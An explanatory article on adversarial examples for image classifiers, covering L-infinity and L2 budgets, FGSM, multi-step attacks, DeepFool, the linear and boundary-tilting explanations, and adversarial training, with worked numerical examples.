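# Adversarial examples under L-infinity and L2 budgets: why small perturbations fool standard image classifiers

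## Image classifiers, perturbations and the two norms

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that people still see the same thing in it, but an image classifier assigns it to a different class. For example, the classifier's output might change from "cat" to "dog" even though the photograph still looks like the same cat. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave two reasons to study this effect. First, face recognition, self-driving cars and malware detection all rely on trained classifiers, so a reliable way to fool one is a security problem. Second, a classifier whose output changes after a barely visible alteration has probably not learned the concept of a cat as well as its accuracy on ordinary photographs suggests.

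Most research on adversarial images limits the attacker to changes of at most a fixed size, measured with either the L-infinity or the L2 norm. Researchers can then replace the vague question of why small changes fool networks with a quantitative one, which is whether any change within the limit makes a given network misclassify a given image.

### Images, logits and gradients

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values (red, green and blue), for a total of 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 converts it to a scale from 0 to 1, where one step in the file equals about 0.004. An image is then a vector x with 3,072 entries, or a point in 3,072-dimensional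 space, and altering the image moves the point. The altered image is x + δ, where δ is the perturbation.

A classifier is a function that takes an image x and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class y. The loss is close to zero when that probability is near one and large when it is near zero.

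Suppose, to keep the sums short, that there are only three classes, and that a photograph of a cat gets the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the loss is about 0.17. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit,

m(x) = z_y(x) − max_{c ≠ y} z_c(x),

where z_c(x) is the logit of class c. Here it is 3 − 1 = 2. If a perturbation brings the cat logit down to 1.9 and the dog logit up to 2.1, the margin is −0.2 and the classifier is wrong. Fooling a classifier means pushing the margin below zero.

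The input gradient shows which way to push. It is a list of 3,072 rates, one for each colour value, and each rate gives how fast the margin (or the loss) changes as that value changes. If the rate for the red value of some pixel is −0.5, then raising that value by 0.01 lowers the margin by about 0.005. For a small perturbation these effects simply add up:

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₃₀₇₂δ₃₀₇₂,

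where g is the gradient of the margin at x. The formula is an approximation, and it can fail further away from x. Software computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, with the same procedure that training uses for the weights, so an attacker who holds the network gets it cheaply.

### The WideResNet-28-10

A common network for CIFAR-10 is the WideResNet-28-10, a design that Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). Its basic operation is the convolution. A filter, a small grid of weights covering 3 × 3 positions, slides over the image; at each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a channel, with high values wherever the local pattern resembles the filter. The first layer turns the three colour channels into 16. Then come twelve residual blocks in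 three groups of four: the first group has 160 channels at the full 32 × 32 resolution, the second 320 at 16 × 16, the third 640 at 8 × 8. Each block runs through the same sequence twice, namely batch normalisation, a ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) and a 3 × 3 convolution. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread. The block then adds the result to its own input:

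x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, W_l).

F stands for the operations inside block l, and W_l for their weights. The x_l outside F is the skip connection, which lets the signal, and during training the gradient, bypass the block. This makes it possible to train networks with very many layers. After the last group, the network averages each of the 640 channels over its 64 positions, and a final layer computes the ten logits as weighted sums of those averages.

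The 10 in the name is the widening factor, so the blocks have ten times as many channels as those of the original, thin residual network. The 28 is the number of convolutional layers. *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) gives the depth as 6N + 4, where N is the number of blocks in each group. For N = 4, the blocks contain 24 convolutions. The other four are the first layer and three 1 × 1 convolutions on the skip connections, one at the start of each group, where the number of channels changes and plain addition would not work.

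The network has about 36.5 million parameters, some 730 for every training image, yet it still classifies well. Zagoruyko and Komodakis reported a test error of 4.00%, and Mądry and colleagues got 95.2% of test images right with a similar network, also widened by a factor of 10. After training, batch normalisation is a fixed rescaling, and the ReLU is the only nonlinear operation. The logits are therefore a piecewise linear function of the image, and the sum in the gradient formula above is exact for each logit within any region where no ReLU switches on or off.

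### The L-infinity and L2 norms

The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single colour value, and the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²),

with d the number of colour values.

Suppose an image has four values, (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), and an attacker changes each by 0.03, some up and some down, to get (0.23, 0.47, 0.73, 0.87). The L-infinity norm of this perturbation, which is the largest change to any single value, is 0.03. Its L2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between the two images, is √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06. If another attacker changes only the second value, from 0.50 to 0.56, both norms are 0.06. The two perturbations are therefore the same size in L2, but the second is twice as large in L-infinity.

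The budget, or radius, ε is the largest norm that a perturbation may have. The set of points within the budget is called a ball, whatever its shape. Under L-infinity, each colour value may change independently by up to ε in either direction, so the ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε, centred on the original image. Under L2, the limit applies to the changes combined, so a large change to one colour value leaves less room for changes to the others, and the ball is a solid sphere of radius ε. With only two colour values, the cube would be a square and the sphere would be a disc.

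The middle of each face of the cube is at a straight-line distance of ε from the centre, but a corner, where every value has changed by the full ε, is at a distance of ε√d, which is much further in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10, √d is √3,072, or about 55. An L-infinity budget therefore permits perturbations with an L2 norm about 55 times the budget, provided that they change every value by the full ε. This makes a budget in one norm hard to interpret until it is converted to the other.

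Mądry and colleagues use a two-dimensional sketch to show how L-infinity balls affect classification. A straight line separates two groups of points without a mistake, but it cuts through some of the L-infinity balls around the points, which are squares in two dimensions. Any point in a square that falls on the wrong side of the line is an adversarial example. The sketch also shows a boundary that avoids all the squares, but it is much more crooked than the line.

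### The formal definition and the threat model

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a benchmark for comparing the robustness of classifiers, define a successful adversarial perturbation for an image x with correct class y as a vector δ such that

argmax_c z_c(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where argmax_c picks out the class with the highest logit. The altered image x + δ is the adversarial example. Nothing in the formula checks that a person would still see class y. That condition enters through the choice of ε: the budget has to be small enough that no permitted change alters the true class. If someone picked a budget so large that a cat could turn into a recognisable dog within it, the formula would count the classifier's correct answer "dog" as an error.

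A threat model defines what the attacker knows and may do. In the usual one for these norms, the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it (the white-box setting), but cannot change the weights or the training data. The attacker may design a separate perturbation for each image, and any wrong class counts as a success, whereas a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class. The perturbation must stay within the budget, and every colour value in the altered image must stay between 0 and 1. The code examples that Croce and colleagues publish with the *RobustBench* software set these bounds explicitly. The bounds further restrict the perturbation where a colour value is already close to 0 or 1. For example, a value of 0.99 can rise by no more than 0.01, whatever the budget.

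The attacker is deliberately given full knowledge of the network, because a network that withstands such an attacker also withstands any weaker one with the same budget. However, the budgets cover only small changes to colour values. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet it changes many colour values by large amounts and falls far outside any small L-infinity or L2 ball around the original. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robustness to small perturbations in these norms as necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier.

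### Accuracy and minimum distance

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share that it gets right under every perturbation within the budget, so a single successful perturbation makes an image count as wrong. Leaving the image unchanged is always within the budget, so an image misclassified without any perturbation also counts as wrong, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

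A finer measure asks, for each image separately, how large the smallest successful perturbation is. This is the minimum distance:

ρ(x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε makes the classifier wrong at x + δ }.

*Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, defines the same quantity as pointwise robustness. It is the distance, measured in the chosen norm, from the image to the nearest point where the margin falls to zero. This distance is zero for images that the classifier already gets wrong.

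The minimum distances of all the test images determine robust accuracy at every radius, because robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of images with ρ(x) > ε. For example, suppose ten images have minimum distances of 0, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.45. Clean accuracy is 90%, since one image has distance zero. At a radius of 0.11, six images have a greater distance, so robust accuracy is 60%. It is 20% at 0.25 and zero at 0.50. Plotted against the radius, robust accuracy starts at clean accuracy and never rises. The whole curve is much more informative than any one point on it. Robust accuracy at 0.50, for instance, would also be zero if all ten distances were below 0.01.

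In practice nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that the computing time of every known method grows explosively with the size of the problem. Researchers instead run attacks, which are procedures that search for a successful perturbation. A successful attack shows that the network can be fooled on that image, and anyone can check this by feeding the altered image to the network. When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so the measured figure is an upper estimate of robust accuracy. Likewise, the smallest perturbation that an attack finds is an upper estimate of the minimum distance. If an attack brings measured robust accuracy down to zero, the estimate is exact for the images tested, because no better attack could lower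 it further.

### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on unaltered images small:

min_θ E[ L(θ, x, y) ],

where E stands for the average over images and their labels. In practice training also uses random flips and slightly shifted crops of the images, as Zagoruyko and Komodakis did, but no step of it searches for the change that would do the most harm. Adversarial training adds that search. For each image it first looks for the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image:

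min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and standard training is the special case in which ε is zero.

A low average loss on unaltered images does not directly limit the loss a short distance away from them. On the public RobustBench leaderboard, a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0.0% at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. At that radius, the vulnerability extends beyond ambiguous images and those with an unusually small margin.

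## 2013 to 2016: the discovery and the linear explanation

### Evading malware detectors

Much of the early research on fooling classifiers came from computer security, where spammers and malware authors have an obvious motive to evade detection. The first methods worked only on linear classifiers and some close relatives. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) gave a method for any classifier whose score has a gradient. Its classifiers return a single score, positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious file and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a step goes beyond a set distance from the original, the algorithm moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region before the next step. Projected gradient descent,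 which later became the standard attack on image classifiers, uses the same loop.

They demonstrated the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 grey values per image. They trained a linear support vector machine on 100 images to tell a 3 from a 7. This type of classifier places a flat boundary between two classes, as far as possible from the nearest training points. The budget limited the sum of all changes to 5,000 grey levels, an average of about 6 levels out of 255 per pixel. The attack turned a correctly classified 3 into an image that the classifier reliably classified as a 7, although it only weakly resembled one.

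The more realistic test used PDF files, which the classifiers judged by how often certain keywords occurred. Removing objects from a PDF can corrupt it, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding five to ten was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine. An attacker without access to the classifier did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files labelled with the classifier's answers, then attacking the substitute.

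Neural networks at first looked much more robust. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions of the score, where the gradient is close to zero and the descent stops almost at once. When they added a term that pulled the search towards regions with many legitimate files, the attack succeeded far more often. This is an early case of a weak attack making a network look safer than it was. They suggested that classifiers are vulnerable because training barely constrains the score where there are no examples. A classifier can therefore have "blind spots", empty regions that it counts as legitimate.

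### Adversarial images for deep networks

Deep networks had just become the best image classifiers when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that they could make such a network misclassify an image with a change that people hardly notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. For an image x and a wrong class t, they looked for the shortest perturbation that produces t:

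minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that the classifier assigns class t to x + δ, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

A condition on the predicted class is awkward for gradient methods, because the class jumps from one value to another. They therefore replaced it with a loss. In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a later paper on attacks, the new problem is

minimise c‖δ‖₂² + L(x + δ, t),

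where L is the loss for the target class and c sets the price of a long perturbation. If c is very large, the perturbation stays tiny and the class does not change. If c is very small, the class changes but the perturbation is longer than necessary. The attack tries different values of c and solves the problem for each with L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. The loss of a deep network has many local minima, so the result is only an upper estimate of the minimum distance.

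The method found a visually close adversarial example for every image tested, on every network. It made AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, classify a varied set of pictures as ostriches. Over 64 examples, the root mean square change per pixel value averaged 0.0065, less than two steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

On MNIST they attacked three linear classifiers, two networks with two hidden layers, and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. The linear classifiers differed in their weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The table gives the average distortion that reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Multiplying the root mean square distortion by √784 = 28 converts it to an L2 norm.

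| Classifier | Test error | Root mean square change | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

The deep networks made far fewer errors on ordinary digits than the linear classifiers, yet they were about as easy to fool as the linear classifier with the least weight decay. Random noise was much less harmful. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the adversarial distortion, caused no errors in either of the two-layer networks. Even at a standard deviation of 1, which leaves the digits hardly readable, the classifier illustrated in the paper was right about half the time.

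Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples made for one network fool another. They split the 60,000 training images into halves and trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. Adversarial test images made for the first network fooled the second 26.2% of the time. The third network, which had the same layer sizes as the first but had seen none of the same images, misclassified 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% for images with Gaussian noise of about the same size. Transfer between training sets was therefore weak, but stronger than the effect of noise. A minimal perturbation moves an image just past the first network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further away. Enlarging the perturbations to a root mean square of 0.1 raised the error to 98% on the second network and 43% on the third, while noise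 of that size caused less than 3% error.

This was puzzling, because a network that generalises well to new images should not fail right next to almost every one of them. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability that are spread densely through the space of images, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016) later made the analogy concrete in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, with a classifier that has to tell positive numbers from negative ones and is right on every irrational number but wrong on every rational one. A number picked at random from an interval is irrational with probability one, so the classifier passes any random test. Yet every test number has rational numbers, and therefore errors, arbitrarily close to it. The analogy shows that a classifier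 can be highly accurate and still have errors everywhere, but it does not explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

For each of AlexNet's eight layers with weights, Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, so they allow a small perturbation to change the output greatly. The researchers pointed out that large limits do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small ones would rule them out.

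### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and Szegedy, who had both worked on the earlier paper, soon rejected the pocket explanation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), they and Shlens argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. They pointed out that simple linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, so an explanation need not depend on the complexity of deep networks.

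A linear score w·x is the sum of the input values, each multiplied by its weight. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. If an attacker changes each of the n input values by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εan, where a is the average absolute value of the weights. Each change may have a negligible effect, but the effects of thousands of changes add up. The L-infinity norm of the perturbation remains ε however many values the image has.

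Goodfellow and colleagues noted that designers deliberately make deep networks nearly linear so that they are easier to train by gradient descent. ReLU units are linear on either side of zero, and designers tune older sigmoid units to stay mostly in the middle of their range, where they are close to linear. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this near-linearity also makes the networks easy to attack using gradients.

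### The largest first-order change under each norm

To first order, a perturbation δ changes a function with gradient g by g·δ. The attacker tries to make this dot product as large as possible within the budget, and the best δ depends on the norm.

Under L-infinity, each δᵢ has its own limit of ε. The term gᵢδᵢ is therefore at most ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches this value when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Adding up the terms gives

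max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} g·δ = ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁, at δ = ε sign(g).

Under L2, the changes share one budget. The product g·δ equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is at most 1, and it reaches 1 when δ points exactly along the gradient:

max_{‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε} g·δ = ε‖g‖₂, at δ = εg/‖g‖₂.

The norm on the gradient is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. L1 is the dual of L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual.

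A gradient with four entries, (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4), shows the difference. Its L1 norm is 1.2 and its L2 norm is about 0.68. With an L-infinity budget of 0.03, the best perturbation is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03), which raises the function by 0.036. This perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.06. With an L2 budget of 0.06, the best perturbation is about (0.044, −0.018, 0.009, −0.035), which changes the values with the steepest rates the most and raises the function slightly more, by 0.041.

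To lower the margin, the attacker reverses the signs. The margin reaches zero once the largest possible decrease equals its current value, so the first-order estimates of the minimum distance are

ρ∞(x) ≈ m(x)/‖g‖₁ and ρ₂(x) ≈ m(x)/‖g‖₂.

For a linear classifier with two classes, both distances are exact if we ignore the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. With more classes, we compute the distance for each wrong class and take the smallest. An image is therefore easy to attack when its margin is small compared with the dual norm of the gradient. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes the network more confident but leaves these distances unchanged, because the margin and the gradient both grow tenfold.

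Goodfellow and colleagues applied the L-infinity result to the training loss:

δ = ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

They called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one backward pass and one step, whereas L-BFGS optimises repeatedly. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, it finds the perturbation in the L-infinity ball that increases the loss most, but for a deep network it gives only a good approximation.

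The guess worked well on the networks of the time. With ε = 0.007, less than two steps on the 255-step pixel scale, it changed how GoogLeNet, a deep ImageNet classifier, classified a photograph. On MNIST they used ε = 0.25. They defended this large budget by arguing that nearly all the pixels are either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits. A linear softmax classifier then misclassified 99.9% of the test images. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15%. They had preprocessed those images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε is not directly comparable to a budget on the scale from 0 to 1.

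They also plotted the logits of a maxout network while moving an image steadily along the attack direction. The logits changed in long, nearly straight stretches, and once the image had crossed into a wrong class, it stayed misclassified over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny scattered pockets. It also suggested why they transfer between networks. If adversarial examples fill broad regions, and networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, then a direction that harms one network will often harm another. To test this, they took examples made for the maxout network that a linear classifier also misclassified. The two models agreed on the wrong class in 84.6% of cases. A radial basis function network, which is far from linear because its units respond only near particular points, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3%.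 These results are consistent with a linear component common to many models, though the linear classifier did not reproduce all of the errors. Later work explains transfer by the features that different networks learn from the same data.

### A linear score with 3,072 weights

An example on the scale of a CIFAR-10 image shows the size of the effect. Suppose a linear classifier computes the score w·x + b with 3,072 weights, each either 0.01 or −0.01, and a positive score means "cat" while a negative one means "dog". Changing any single input value from 0 to 1 moves the score by only 0.01.

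The L1 norm of the weights is 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets the attacker shift the score by 8/255 × 30.72, or about 0.96. The L2 norm of the weights is 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55, so an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a shift of about 0.28.

Now suppose that each value changes by 8/255 with a random sign. The contributions are as large as before, about 0.0003 each, but roughly half raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The sum of n independent terms of equal size and random sign is typically about √n times the size of one term, which here is 55 × 0.0003, or about 0.017. The worst-case change in the score is about 55 times as large, although the two perturbations have the same L-infinity and L2 norms.

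If a photograph of a cat has a score of 0.5, the smallest L-infinity perturbation that brings it to the boundary is 0.5/30.72, or about 4/255. The smallest L2 perturbation is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.9. An L2 attack with a budget of 0.5 would therefore fail, while an L-infinity attack at 8/255 would succeed with about twice the budget it needs. Random signs at 8/255 would reach the boundary only if their sum were 29 times its typical size, which in practice never happens.

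Under L-infinity, the ratio of the worst shift to a typical random one is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which reaches its maximum of √d when the weights are equal. For weights drawn from a bell curve, it would be about 44 instead of 55. Under L2, the ratio is about √d whatever the weights are.

### Adversarial and random noise in real networks

The same calculation explains why training on random noise gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST images with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. These networks misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial images, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise. Random noise has almost no component along the harmful direction, so it rarely produces a difficult training example. Training on examples from the fast gradient sign method lowered the error to 17.9% against that one-step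 attack.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial perturbations in linear and quadratic classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this analysis to general non-linear classifiers, using the L2 norm. They compared the distance needed to change an image's class in a random direction with the minimum distance in any direction, ρ₂.

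For a linear classifier, the answer follows from geometry. Only the component of a perturbation perpendicular to the boundary moves the image closer to it. In d dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of only about 1/√d in any given direction, so a random perturbation has to be about √d times as long as the shortest one that reaches the boundary. The cat photograph above, at a distance of 0.9 from the boundary, would need a random perturbation of length about 50. The largest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images, from all black to all white, is 55.

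Fawzi and colleagues then considered an attacker who has partial freedom. Someone picks m directions at random, and the attacker may combine these as harmfully as possible but may not leave the subspace they span. A random subspace of this kind typically contains a share √(m/d) of the length of the gradient, so the predicted distance is

√(d/m) × ρ₂(x).

The factor is 1 when m = d and the attacker has full freedom, and it rises to √d when m = 1 and the noise is completely random. If the attacker controls a random 1% of the dimensions, about 31 for CIFAR-10, the factor is only 10. A perturbation can therefore be almost entirely random and still be small.

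For a curved boundary, the proof requires an upper limit on the curvature, defined as one divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its most sharply bent point. The limit becomes stricter as m shrinks, because the perturbation must be larger when fewer directions are available, and the boundary must stay nearly flat over that whole distance for the linear formula to hold.

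The measurements agreed closely with the formula. On 1,000 images per network, Fawzi and colleagues divided the distance they found by the predicted one, so 1 means perfect agreement. With 1% of the dimensions, the average was 1.10 for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, and 1.04 for VGG-19, a much deeper network, on ImageNet. With a quarter of the dimensions, all four networks were within 0.01 of the prediction. These averages do not include completely random noise, which the paper illustrates with a single ImageNet photograph. In that example, √d is close to 400 and the noise that changes the class is plainly visible. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, later extended the analysis to noise drawn evenly from balls in other norms, and reported that the bounds also accurately predicted the behaviour of deep networks.

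These results concern a ratio, so a classifier with a minimum distance of 20 and one with a minimum distance of 0.2 could both have the ratio √d, but nobody would call the first one vulnerable. The theory explains why networks can tolerate noise and still have adversarial examples nearby, but not why the minimum distance is so small.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin disputed the linear explanation on this point. They argued that the perturbation's effect grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score itself, and if both grow in proportion, a larger image is no easier to attack. They enlarged the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, which multiplied the number of dimensions by about 51, and added a little noise. A linear support vector machine had an error of 2.7% at both sizes. The L2 norm of the perturbation that made it misclassify 99% of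 the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the image's width, so the change per pixel stayed about the same and looked no smaller.

Interpolation adds pixels without adding detail, so neighbouring pixels give the same evidence for a class, and the classifier's score grows in proportion to the attack's effect on it. The experiment therefore shows that dimension alone does not create vulnerability, but it does not settle what happens when larger images contain new detail. Researchers debated separately how networks' gradients change with image size.

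Their second counterexample is a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class gave weights near zero to the left half and equal weights to the right. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, which takes an L-infinity perturbation of 0.5 and produces an image that people also see as halfway between the classes. The classifier is robust even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs. In the formula for the minimum distance, its margin is large compared with the L1 norm of its gradient.

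Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples arise when a classifier's decision boundary is tilted so that it lies close to the data. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Training examples barely constrain the boundary in the directions where images hardly vary, so it can tilt far along them with almost no effect on accuracy.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose that one class lies at −1 on a horizontal axis and the other at +1, and that the points vary vertically by only about 0.001. A vertical boundary through zero separates the classes, and every point is about 1 away from it. Rotating the boundary by 89 degrees makes it run almost along the horizontal axis. Accuracy is as good as before, because a point would need a vertical deviation about 17 times the usual one to end up on the wrong side. But the points are now only about 0.017 from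 the boundary, so an attacker can push one across with a tiny vertical step, in a direction in which real data barely vary.

Their own calculation used two bell-shaped distributions, one with a variance a million times smaller than the other. Tilting a boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the narrow direction changed the predicted class of only 0.2% of the points. They measured the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between a classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose average image is closest. In their experiments with support vector machines, strong regularisation kept this angle small, while weak regularisation let the boundary tilt until it overfitted the training data.

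The mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and for deep networks tilting remained only a possible explanation. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions of low variance. This would explain why adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks stay closer to the set of natural images, but other explanations also fit that observation. Tilting is compatible with the dual-norm formula. It offers a reason why the margin could be small compared with the gradient, and the formula gives the perturbation that exploits this small margin.

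### Linearity along the attack direction

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) directly tested the premise of the linear explanation. They wrote an algorithm that finds every point on a straight line through image space where a ReLU network passes from one of its linear pieces to the next. They applied it to lines from test images to fast gradient sign versions that the network classified differently, and to random lines of the same length.

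These lines crossed many pieces, whereas each would lie within a single piece if networks were exactly linear around an image. The attack lines also tended to cross more pieces than the random ones. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the median ratio was 1.36, although about a quarter of the attack lines crossed no more pieces than the random ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that the linear explanation doesn't require exact linearity, since many pieces with nearly the same slope would also be enough. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line, and found an average difference of more than 250%. They concluded that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption.

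That conclusion holds for exact linearity, and it also makes the first-order formula doubtful as a prediction of how far the logits will move. An attack needs much less than that. The true change in the margin adds up the slopes met on the way:

m(x + δ) − m(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇m(x + tδ)·δ dt.

Only the component of the gradient along δ enters this sum. The components in the thousands of other directions can change greatly without affecting it. The slope along δ can vary too, and the attack still succeeds as long as the total decrease exceeds the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 and the initial slope predicts a fall of 10. If the slope is −10 for the first tenth of the way, −3 for the next four tenths and −1 for the remaining half, the actual fall is 1 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 2.7. The predicted fall is almost four times the actual one, but the network still misclassifies the image. Every attack line in the experiment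 ended in a changed class, so the initial gradient had pointed in a harmful direction on each line, even though the slope changed along the way.

The high error rates that Goodfellow and colleagues obtained with a single step support this weaker claim. Where one step fails, the gradient may have changed too much during the step, and attacks that recompute it after every small step can correct for this. But "too linear" is a poor description of the cause, because a linear function is easy to push across a boundary only if its slope is large. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist perturbations had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance than normally trained ones, so the resistant networks were closer to linear around each image.

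## 2016 to 2020: stronger attacks and a common test

The fast gradient sign method uses its whole budget in a single step. If the gradient changes along the way, the step can end at a point that the network still classifies correctly, even though another point within the budget would fool it. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner chose a random wrong class for each image and searched for the smallest single step that produced it. On a small CIFAR-10 network, they found one for only 51% of the images. Taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time worked for all of them, with perturbations about half as large (an average L-infinity norm of 0.014 instead of 0.029). On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, a single step worked for 2% of the images and many small steps worked for 99%.

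A researcher who tests only with single-step attacks can therefore mistake a vulnerable network for a robust one. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step examples with a large budget and found that the networks learned to recognise those examples but had no robustness to multi-step attacks. They also found that widening a normally trained network made it more resistant to single-step attacks, but width does not protect a network against stronger attacks, as the WideResNet-28-10 shows.

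### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proposed *DeepFool*, a fast way to estimate the minimum distance to a decision boundary. For an exactly linear network, the dual-norm formula gives the distance to the boundary with each wrong class, so the attacker can move straight to the nearest one. DeepFool treats the network as linear, makes that move, and repeats the calculation at the new point to correct the approximation error.

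Let d_c(x) = z_y(x) − z_c(x) be the lead of the original class y over a wrong class c. At each iteration, the algorithm computes this lead and its gradient for every wrong class. It then estimates the L2 distance to each boundary as d_c/‖∇d_c‖₂ and picks the class with the smallest estimate. The move towards that boundary is

r = −d_c ∇d_c/‖∇d_c‖₂² for L2, or r = −d_c sign(∇d_c)/‖∇d_c‖₁ for L-infinity,

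where the L-infinity version also uses ‖∇d_c‖₁ to pick the class. The algorithm stops when the predicted class changes. Because the moves tend to end exactly on the boundary, it finally lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to push the image across.

The nearest class is not always the one with the second-highest logit. Suppose the cat logit leads the dog logit by 2 and the ship logit by 3, and the gradients of these leads have L2 norms of 4 and 10. The estimated distances are 0.5 for dog and 0.3 for ship, so DeepFool moves the image towards ship.

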